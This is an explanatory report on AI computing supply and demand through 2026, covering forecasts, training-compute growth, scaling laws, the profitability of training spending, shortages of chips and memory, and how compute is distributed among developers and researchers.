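Azhar and colleagues were more optimistic in their September 2024 analysis for the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of Boston Consulting Group. They concluded that compute was likely to stay "affordable and widely available" in the coming years. Assuming deliberately high demand and moderate supply, they calculated that running generative AI models would use only about 34% of data centres' AI computing capacity by 2028. Their rounded totals, 2 × 10^30 operations of demand and 4 × 10^30 of supply, would give half.

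On the demand side, they assumed that 20% of small firms and 30% of large ones would make substantial use of generative AI by 2028. Each employee in those firms would have one AI agent, which would process 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. On the supply side, they expected AI computing power to grow about 60-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and by 60% a year after that.

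The 2028 deadline has not arrived, so the 34% figure may still prove right. Events in 2026 went against the broader conclusion, as GPU rental prices rose and AI companies rationed compute to their customers. In May, Epoch AI judged that a compute crunch was probably near, and The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* described technology workers competing to use the most tokens.

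Demand for tokens seems to have grown faster than Azhar and colleagues assumed. They expected each agent token to pass through about 3 trillion weights, which takes 6 trillion operations at two per weight. Their forecast of total demand for 2028 then works out to roughly 10 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated demand in 2026 at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, demand would pass 10 billion between late 2026 and early 2028. Each token may need less compute than Azhar and colleagues assumed, though, since 3 trillion weights is more than ten times their own figure for GPT-4.

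Two omissions matter more for researchers. The 34% covers only inference, and Azhar and colleagues did not estimate whether the remaining capacity would be enough for training and experiments. They also measured supply in operations, with a flat allowance of 50% for delays such as waiting for memory. Agents working on long tasks depend heavily on memory, and Epoch AI expected the crunch to be worst for that kind of work. Azhar and colleagues warned that their forecast could fail, but thought electricity would run short before chips did.

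## How much compute does AI research use, and why does it want more?

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Developers got only a small part of that growth from better hardware and most of the rest by spending more. Their demand is unlikely to level off on its own, because each time they cut a model's errors by the same proportion, they have to multiply the compute they use.

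### What AI companies use compute for

Researchers developing a new language model first test changes to the design or the training data on small models, then repeat the promising ones at larger sizes, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A dollar buys about a third more compute each year, so the cost of developing such an innovation rises by about half annually.

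The main training run, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, use a standard estimate of the compute it takes:

C = 6 × n × d

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

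After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that one form, reasoning training, lets a model think for longer before it answers. The model has to write out every attempt, so much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference and depends on memory bandwidth. Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones.

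More recently, AI researchers have also used compute to run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and watch training runs for faults. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

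### Research and customers

The same companies also need compute to serve their customers, and few of them publish how they divide it. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimates of spending at three companies. Compute of all kinds made up between 57% and 70% of total spending. At the Chinese developer Z.ai, compute for research and training alone made up 58% in the first half of 2025. Since all compute made up at most 70%, research and training accounted for more than four-fifths of Z.ai's compute spending.

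That fraction is probably too high for the largest companies. A developer with few customers spends little on serving them, however large its research programme. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Its annualized revenue then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and serving those customers must have taken much more compute than before.

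In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects a model's inference over its lifetime to take about as much compute as its training. Inference takes a third as many operations per token as training, so the two are equal once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the model with 40 trillion training tokens, that is 120 trillion. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of world demand in 2026 was 200 million tokens a second. A model that handled a tenth of this would reach 120 trillion in about ten weeks, so for the most popular models, inference probably overtakes training well before the model is retired. Providers can skip some of the work when users send the same text again, which would delay that point. The comparison also leaves out the experiments before the training run, so it doesn't show how a whole company divides its compute.

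### Sixteen years of growth

The doubling every 3.4 months that OpenAI reported in 2018 covered only about six years, when researchers were moving from a few GPUs to large clusters, a change that could happen only once. Growth has been slower over the longer period. Epoch AI puts it at four to five times a year since 2010, and Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database in December 2026, gives 4.3 times a year for notable models.

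The data are weakest for the most recent models. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute figure because companies keep the numbers secret. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied there that Claude Opus 4 models had probably needed the equivalent of 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000. Nesov also pointed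 out that the largest Claude models could have used more than 10^26 operations, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used the same figures to argue for regulating models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a threshold he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That makes the statement more credible, although a company might understate its compute to look efficient, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the figures.

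If all the estimates for 2026 were three times too high, estimated growth since 2010 would fall only from 4.3 times a year to 4.0, but estimated growth over the last two years would fall from 4 times a year to 2.3. The long-term trend is therefore fairly secure up to about early 2025, but unclear since then.

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations in 2020. Training compute grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, a little below trend, and by a factor of 2.6 a year from GPT-3 to a Claude model that used 10^26 operations in mid-2026. Training runs at frontier companies in the same year can evidently differ in size by a factor of nine or more.

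A final training run also uses only a small part of a company's compute. An H100 does about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 chips would take about four months to do 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would have used 1.5% of them. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s on average, the run would have cost about $130 million, less than 1% of that spending. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need about 235,000 H100s for the same four months, which is a large commitment but still only a seventh of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025.

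The size of the largest training runs is a poor measure of how much compute researchers want. Anthropic could quadruple its compute every year without its released models growing at the same rate, because experiments, reinforcement learning, failed attempts and customers all use the same chips.

### Bigger budgets

Growth in training compute is the growth in compute per dollar multiplied by the growth in everything else. At four times a year, compute grows in six years by

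4^6 = 4,096

Price-performance that doubles every two and a half years supplies

2^(6 / 2.5) = 5.3

The remaining factor of about 780 (4,096 / 5.3) came from spending more money, running the chips for longer and using numbers with fewer bits, to the extent that the price-performance figure doesn't already include the savings from fewer bits. If developers made their runs four times as long and halved the bits per number, these changes would account for a factor of eight, and spending would still have had to grow about a hundredfold.

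The result does not depend on the exact trend:

| From GPT-3 in mid-2020 to | Total growth | Cheaper compute | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend of 4 times a year, mid-2026 | 4,096× | 5.3× | 780× |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3,000× | 5.7× | 530× |
| A Claude model at 10^26, mid-2026 | 320× | 5.3× | 60× |

Even for the Claude model, budgets and the other changes contributed more than ten times as much as cheaper compute.

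OpenAI's computing power has also grown mostly because it runs more chips. The electrical capacity of its data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Over those two years its computing power grew about 17-fold and its electrical capacity 9.5-fold, so more efficient chips account for a factor of only 1.8.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. Combined with cheaper compute, that is enough to explain the fourfold growth in its computing power. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some of the 2026 increase went to higher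 GPU rents rather than more compute.

A researcher whose budget stayed flat for those six years could run an experiment about five times as large at the end as at the start. But if the leading training runs followed the trend, the ratio of their compute to the researcher's grew by a factor of 780.

### Why the next improvement costs more

Developers have raised their budgets so much because larger models work better. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model's error falls as developers add weights, training text and compute. Error here means the model's average error in predicting the next token, minus the part that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable.

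In the version that Hao and Merrill use, error falls in proportion to n^(−α) as long as the training text grows in step with the model. Compute is 6nd, so if n and d both double, compute quadruples. The number of weights therefore grows only as the square root of compute, and

error = k × C^(−α/2)

where k is a constant. Published estimates of α and of the matching exponent for data range from about 0.18 to 0.37. With α = 0.3, the costs are:

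| Error compared with today's model | Compute compared with today's model |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1× |
| 90% | 2× |
| 81% | 4× |
| 73% | 8× |
| 50% | 100× |
| 25% | 10,000× |

Each 10% cut in the error doubles the compute a developer needs, so each cut costs twice as much as the one before.

Halving the error takes about 100 times the compute. A company whose compute quadruples every year reaches that in a little over three years. A researcher on a fixed budget, who gains only from cheaper hardware, needs almost seven doublings at two and a half years each, or about 17 years. Halving the error takes about 50 times the compute if α is 0.35, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.2. All these figures assume that training methods stay the same, but better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given error.

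A scaling law predicts how much compute an improvement will take, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will want the improvement. Demand for compute keeps growing only while a smaller error makes a model more useful, which has been true so far. The law also doesn't set a point at which a model is finished. A company that stores its customers' records eventually has enough disk space, but there is no similar point at which a developer competing to have the best model has enough compute.

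A shortage of training data could limit how much compute developers want. Hao and Merrill also consider a developer that has used all the text it can get. The best model size then depends on the amount of text D, so the best amount of compute is proportional to D² and doesn't change when hardware improves. If E is the amount of compute a dollar buys, spending on training is proportional to D²/E, so it falls as chips get cheaper. This is one of the few plausible conditions under which better hardware would satisfy developers' demand for training compute.

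*AI in 2030* argues that data is unlikely to run short before 2030. Training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year. High-quality human text is becoming scarce, but developers can add images and video or have models generate new material. Generating material takes compute, so a developer that is short of text may want more chips.

### Cheaper compute and more experiments

The Jevons paradox applies to research too, because falling prices make more experiments worth running. An experiment that costs $1 million and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a $50 million improvement is a bad investment, since its expected value is $500,000. If compute falls to a third of its price, the same experiment is worth running. Researchers have many ideas like this, so a lower price can raise the total they spend.

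According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token of AI models at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Yet Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, so total spending keeps rising. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) add in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Researchers can get last year's results for a fraction of the price, but may have to pay more than before for the best results available.

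OpenAI's staff are an extreme case. The median OpenAI researcher used about $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz's reading of the company's chart. By mid-August the median was more than $600, and one researcher in ten used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A November follow-up with the same main title put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers were using as much as $23,000.

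At $2,400 a day, one person's usage comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Ana, whose grant in the earlier example is $10,000 a year, could work like this for about four days a year. OpenAI values the usage at the prices it charges customers, which are presumably higher than its own computing costs. But when capacity is short, OpenAI cannot sell customers time on the chips that run a researcher's agents, so the list price is a reasonable measure of what the company gives up.

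The agents also create work for the chips that run experiments. By August, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Part of the increase in experiments may have come from the company's larger stock of compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If an agent can write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, researchers will wait for chips more often.

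In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to better protected systems for security reasons, and its researchers quickly used most of the freed compute for other projects. Within a week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in question, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

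This is good evidence of unmet demand inside one of the world's best-equipped laboratories, but only for compute that is free to use. OpenAI had already paid for the chips, so using them for a project of little value was better than leaving them idle. This does not show that the company would have bought more chips for the same projects.

### Is the spending profitable?

Hao and Merrill ask how much a developer should spend on training if its only aim is profit. In their model, a single company decides how many weights and how much text to use, trains a language model and sells tokens. Each customer buys only if the language model is good enough for their tasks. A better language model attracts more customers and lets the company charge more, but it costs more to train and, if it is larger, more to run.

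The answer depends mainly on how much customers will pay for further improvement, which Hao and Merrill describe with a number γ. They measure quality as the inverse of the error, so halving the error doubles the quality. If γ is −1, the price customers will pay rises in a straight line with quality. If γ is 0, each doubling of quality adds the same dollar amount to the price, so each doubling raises the price by a smaller percentage than the last.

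Hao and Merrill start from the weak assumption that γ is 0, in which case the most profitable training budget grows only in proportion to the compute a dollar buys. Hardware progress alone would then justify raising the budget by about a third each year. They find that actual training spending exceeds the profitable level. It would be profitable if γ were about −0.77, which means that customers' willingness to pay hardly declines as models improve. The model implies what developers must believe about their customers, but nobody has measured γ directly, so it is unclear whether they are right.

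Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, according to Epoch AI, with compute alone costing 1.5 times revenue. That looked like overspending, but by May 2026 revenue was reportedly approaching a rate of $45 billion a year, while compute spending in the second quarter was running at about $24 billion a year. Customers valued better models far more than seemed likely from the 2025 figures, which is evidence against the assumption that γ is 0, at least for one company in one very good year.

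The growth may not continue, because if compute spending quadruples every year, revenue eventually has to grow about as fast or investors have to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning to spend tens to hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, well beyond their current profits. But it argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, using Anthropic as its main example.

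Hao and Merrill's company is also a monopoly, whereas real developers have rivals. A developer that trains a smaller model to protect its profits may lose customers to a rival that trains a larger one, so competition can push all developers to spend more than is profitable for the industry as a whole. As long as investors fund this spending, developers will compete with other researchers for the same chips, whether or not the spending is wise.

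## Why were chips and memory scarce in 2026?

Chips and memory were scarce in 2026 because AI companies wanted to expand faster than the few manufacturers of these parts could. The manufacturers had cut investment in 2023 and 2024, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. Even so, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year. Manufacturers' forecasts for the end of the shortage range from 2027 to 2030, and a glut could follow.

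### How fast supply grew

Growth has been 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Both rates are visible in Nvidia's sales. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold (H100-equivalents) | Compared with a year earlier |
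|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 | |
| Q4 2022 | 77,000 | |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| Q4 2023 | 450,000 | 5.8× |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4× |

Nvidia sold about thirteen times as many H100s in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, which was possible only because the chip was new in late 2022 and sales were still small.

Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown after 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not recorded any sales of them by July 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in one quarter as in the quarter before. It shipped about 800,000 chips, an increase of 65%, and the newer ones were more powerful. Together they had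 as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

These figures are all for new sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old at the end of that year. A bad year for chipmakers therefore soon limits how much AI computing the world can do, whereas a bad year for carmakers or builders hardly changes the stock of cars or houses.

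Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for AI agents on long tasks grew faster than ordinary computing power, which grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more and faster memory, which helps agents more than it helps most programs.

### How many tokens could the chips produce?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's AI chips could generate, to compare that with demand. It counted only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. There were enough to fill about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks.

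Epoch AI assumed that every rack ran Kimi K2.6, the open model with a trillion weights, and that each user got at least 35 tokens a second. It then calculated how many tokens a rack could generate, using the earlier rule that the slower of arithmetic and data movement limits its speed.

The calculation also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the predictions are right, the chip produces several tokens each time it reads the weights. For a given number of users, this generates text about three times as fast. It doesn't speed up the processing of prompts, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times.

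After corrections for the inefficiency of real machines, a GB200 rack could write about 400,000 tokens a second in reply to prompts of 8,000 tokens. All the GB200 racks together could write

27,000 × 400,000 = 11 billion tokens a second

and the GB300 racks brought the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts reduced it sharply:

| Prompt length | Typical use | Tokens the chips could write per second |
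|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Between the first row and the last, the prompt gets 16 times longer and capacity falls by a factor of 40. The amount of arithmetic grows faster than the prompt because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones.

Demand was harder to estimate. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that probably included prompts. If prompts were eight times as long as replies, Google was generating about 130 million tokens a second, far below what the Blackwell chips could produce. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, and Epoch AI concluded that the chips could handle that too, at least for short and medium prompts.

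Epoch AI also estimated what software engineers might want, since they are the heaviest users. There are about 30 million of them, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day, which makes 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million written tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million written tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. The two cases give

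14 million × 1 million / 86,400 seconds = 160 million tokens a second

14 million × 25 million / 86,400 seconds = 4 billion tokens a second

Epoch AI rounds the first figure to 200 million. The second figure is much too high as an estimate of use in 2026, because Apple's $300 is a limit and most engineers work for companies with far less money. Even the first figure is based on the assumption that every engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as the average Meta employee.

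Most of the case for a coming shortage therefore depends on growth rates. Token counts at Google and across all providers were growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold. If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.9-fold a year. Engineers' demand would reach the 6 billion tokens a second available for coding agents in about five months if it started at the high estimate, or in just over three years if it started at the low one. If capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, as Li found for agents, those times would lengthen to about six months and more than four years.

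The estimate has other uncertainties that are just as large. Counting the other 60% of the world's computing power would raise the estimated capacity. Setting chips aside for training and research would lower it, as would assuming models larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. More efficient models need less computing for each token, but they also attract new users. The estimate makes a shortage plausible, especially for agents, but doesn't show when one would begin.

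Agents also increase demand for the ordinary kinds of memory used in laptops and phones. Their long conversations build up caches that no longer fit in the HBM beside the processor, so providers move part of them to DRAM and solid-state drives, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware.

### Three parts from a few factories

Nvidia and Google design AI chips but do not manufacture them. An AI chip needs three main things:

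- Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints them on round slices of silicon called wafers and cuts the wafers up.
- HBM, the stacked memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of it.
- Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and the memory stacks on a single base. TSMC does most of this too.

The scarcest of three inputs, dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, limits the number of finished chips. Suppose there are enough dies for 12 million chips, enough HBM for 8 million and enough packaging for 9 million. The industry can make 8 million chips. If memory makers double their output of HBM, the industry can still make only 9 million, because packaging is now the limit.

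Even when every factory has spare capacity, an order takes months to fill. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before it ships.

The same analysis estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

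The shares alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because manufacturers make HBM mainly for AI chips, and AI companies would buy most of it even in a glut. The shares do show that AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers, who used far more of them than AI companies did. To get more HBM, AI companies needed memory makers to produce more, because no other industry had much to give up.

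The estimates of the shares seem sound. Epoch AI calculates the designers' consumption and the world's supply separately, so an error could make estimated consumption exceed estimated supply. It puts the probability of this at about 5% for HBM in 2025 and close to zero for packaging. The estimates also show about 38% of HBM going to buyers outside the four companies in late 2024, which is consistent with reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it at the time, ahead of American export controls.

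AI's share of advanced dies was only 12% on average across several generations of manufacturing, but wafers for one of those generations soon became scarce. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which was running at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that it was near or above 100% by late 2025. TSMC got above 100% partly by delaying maintenance on its machines.

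AI companies had also become much more important customers for TSMC. AI chips brought in around a third of its revenue in July 2026 (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*). Their share of wafers had not necessarily nearly tripled from 12%, because an AI wafer may bring in more money than an average one and TSMC's revenue includes packaging and older kinds of chips.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. True demand was probably lower, because customers order more than they need when they fear rationing. But according to CNAS, TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and Google reportedly could not make as many chips as it had planned for 2026.

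### Why manufacturers could not catch up

Chipmakers work in clean rooms because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and new clean rooms take years to build. TSMC, for example, takes two to four years to build a factory. The factory also needs lithography machines, which print extremely fine patterns on the silicon, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced kind. So output in 2026 depended mostly on decisions manufacturers made between 2022 and 2024.

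Chips and memory were scarce in 2026 because the companies that make them had decided to invest less just as demand was growing. Spending on AI chips surged after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022.

One reason was the boom and bust in chip orders that began during the pandemic. Carmakers cancelled their chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a slump. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already given the capacity to other customers, and unfinished cars sat on factory lots waiting for chips worth a few dollars. The car industry lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Chip buyers then placed the same order with several suppliers to make sure they got enough. Chipmakers expanded to meet these inflated orders and were left with idle factories and large losses.

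Memory makers had been through many cycles of shortage and glut. When prices rise, every company builds factories, which open together two or three years later, often after demand has cooled. Prices then collapse, and some companies go bankrupt. More than 20 significant companies made memory in the 1990s, and three dominate the market now. The remaining companies lost money in 2023, so they cut investment just as AI companies were starting to buy much more.

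TSMC had similar worries. Wei said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it", and warned that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it expects them to keep buying if AI companies stop.

Each manufacturer had good reason to be cautious about adding capacity. Building too much can bankrupt a manufacturer, while building too little loses it some sales but lets it charge more for the rest. Most of the harm from building too little fell on customers, who had no other large suppliers to turn to.

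The design of HBM made the memory shortage worse, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The 13.4 terabytes of HBM in one 72-chip GB200 rack use as much wafer area as 40 to 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, which would be enough for roughly 1,300 to 1,700 desktop computers with 32 gigabytes each.

Suppose memory makers have 100 wafers, each of which can hold 1 unit of ordinary DRAM or 0.29 units of HBM. They move 20 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM:

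| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for HBM | 10 | 30 |
| Wafers for ordinary DRAM | 90 | 70 |
| Units of HBM | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Units of ordinary DRAM | 90 | 70 |
| Total units of memory | 92.9 | 78.7 |

HBM supply triples, but everyone else gets 22% less memory and total memory output falls by 15%, even though no factory closes or slows down.

In earlier decades, manufacturers could have made up much of the loss by fitting more bits on each wafer. Memory density has improved only slowly since the mid-2010s, so they now need more factories. New generations of AI chips also carry more HBM than earlier ones, so demand for memory grows faster than the number of chips.

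### From packaging to power to wafers

The tightest constraint changed several times between 2023 and 2026:

| Period | Tightest constraint | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | TSMC expanded its packaging lines |
| 2024 and 2025 | Power for data centres | Chip orders outgrew factory capacity |
| Late 2025 | HBM | Memory makers began moving wafers to HBM |
| 2026 | Logic wafers and memory | New factories were still years away |

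The table simplifies a disputed history. CNAS names power as the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI names packaging and HBM for 2025. Both could be right, because a shortage of HBM limits how many chips the industry can make, while a particular company may not have enough electricity to switch on the chips it gets. In late 2025 Microsoft was still worried mainly about energy. A few months later OpenAI's executives said that chips had replaced power as their main limit. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth".

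Packaging was the constraint that most clearly eased. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase in two years. By 2026 SemiAnalysis was calling packaging "tight but easing". But analysts still cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of packaging limits.

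One shortage can also cause the next. A company that expects to run out of electricity orders fewer chips, because it could not power them. Chipmakers see weaker demand and build less. When the company finds more power, there are too few chips to buy. This may have happened in 2024, when the usual complaint was a lack of power and chipmakers were investing less than in 2022.

Different chips also competed for scarce wafers. In March 2026 regulatory uncertainty held up Nvidia's sales of the H200, an older chip, to China, so Nvidia moved the H200's TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered. Making more older chips therefore means making fewer new ones. CNAS expects ordinary CPUs to run short next, because agents that browse the web and run programs rely on them as well as on GPUs.

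### Prices

CNAS found in May 2026 that an H100 chip cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Computation per dollar grows 2.3-fold in three years on average, so the rent of an H100 should have fallen by more than half in that time to compete with newer chips.

Memory prices rose much faster. According to CNAS, the prices of some types of DRAM rose by more than 600% in 2025, and flash by more than 300%. After falling for most of the previous seventy years, memory prices were back at their 2007 level by August 2026.

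A comparison of revenue with shipments shows how little extra memory the higher prices produced. In one year, revenue from DRAM rose 369% while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price therefore multiplied by

4.69 / 1.04 = 4.5

At the old price, the extra memory sold would have raised revenue by 4%. Nearly all the increase in revenue came from higher prices. Part of the rise in the average price may reflect a shift towards HBM, which costs more per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, but ordinary memory also became much more expensive, so the shift was not the main cause.

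The price of HBM is harder to track. Stanford notes that manufacturers sell it only to AI chip makers, under confidential contracts, so the only figures are occasional estimates by analysts. Manufacturers had often committed their output of ordinary memory under long-term contracts too, so a buyer without one might find no extra capacity at any price.

Industry analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11% in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13%. The lower sales freed some memory for AI. Even Meta decided to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it could not get new servers fast enough. Higher prices also meant that academic researchers could buy less with the same grant.

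### Relief or glut

The people who make the chips disagree about when supply will catch up:

| Source | Forecast or commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| C. C. Wei, TSMC (April 2026) | Supply can meet demand | 2027 |
| TSMC's 2-nanometre process | Customers have booked all the capacity | Through 2028 |
| Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix | Memory shortage could continue | Until 2030 |
| Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | Supply well short of demand | "Foreseeable future" |

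The later dates fit the time it takes to build a factory. Manufacturers began investing heavily again in 2026, and a factory begun that year would open between 2028 and 2030. Wei's date of 2027 depends on capacity that TSMC was already adding, and CNAS doubts that capacity will be enough. Customers had already booked the whole output of a fourth factory in Arizona that TSMC had not started building. In September 2026, five months after Wei's forecast, Nvidia still expected to fall about $100 billion short of its customers' needs in 2027.

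A full order book for 2028 can overstate demand, because customers may be reserving more capacity than they will use, as they did during the pandemic. Memory makers also have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who believe them will sign long contracts at high prices. The 2030 prediction is the least certain, since it depends on AI demand four years ahead.

The opposite danger is that the new factories open just as demand slows. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Howell (2026) names overcapacity as one of the risks of the present boom. A modest forecasting error would be enough to cause it. If manufacturers plan for demand to double every year for two years, they build for four times today's demand. If demand grows 50% a year instead, it reaches only 2.25 times today's level, and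 44% of the capacity stands idle.

Prices would then fall sharply, and researchers could buy memory and rent chips cheaply for a year or two. TSMC could fill some of its idle lines with orders from phone makers, as it did before the AI boom. Memory makers would have more trouble, because they would still have to pay for their machines while losing money on every chip. They would probably cut investment again, as they did in 2023, and supply would again be slow to catch up when demand next surged.

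## Which researchers get the compute?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had between 20% and 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A typical academic AI researcher in a 2024 survey could use about four GPUs at a time. Public programmes give university groups computing time, but the programmes' budgets are tiny compared with what companies spend. But researchers in a 2022 survey worried more about finding skilled people and good data than about compute, perhaps because they had chosen projects their machines could handle.

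### Who had the chips in 2025

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power each leading AI developer used, counting both owned and rented chips. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The estimate for Anthropic is based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about its rival.

| Company | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
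|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| World total in operation | 12 to 16 million |

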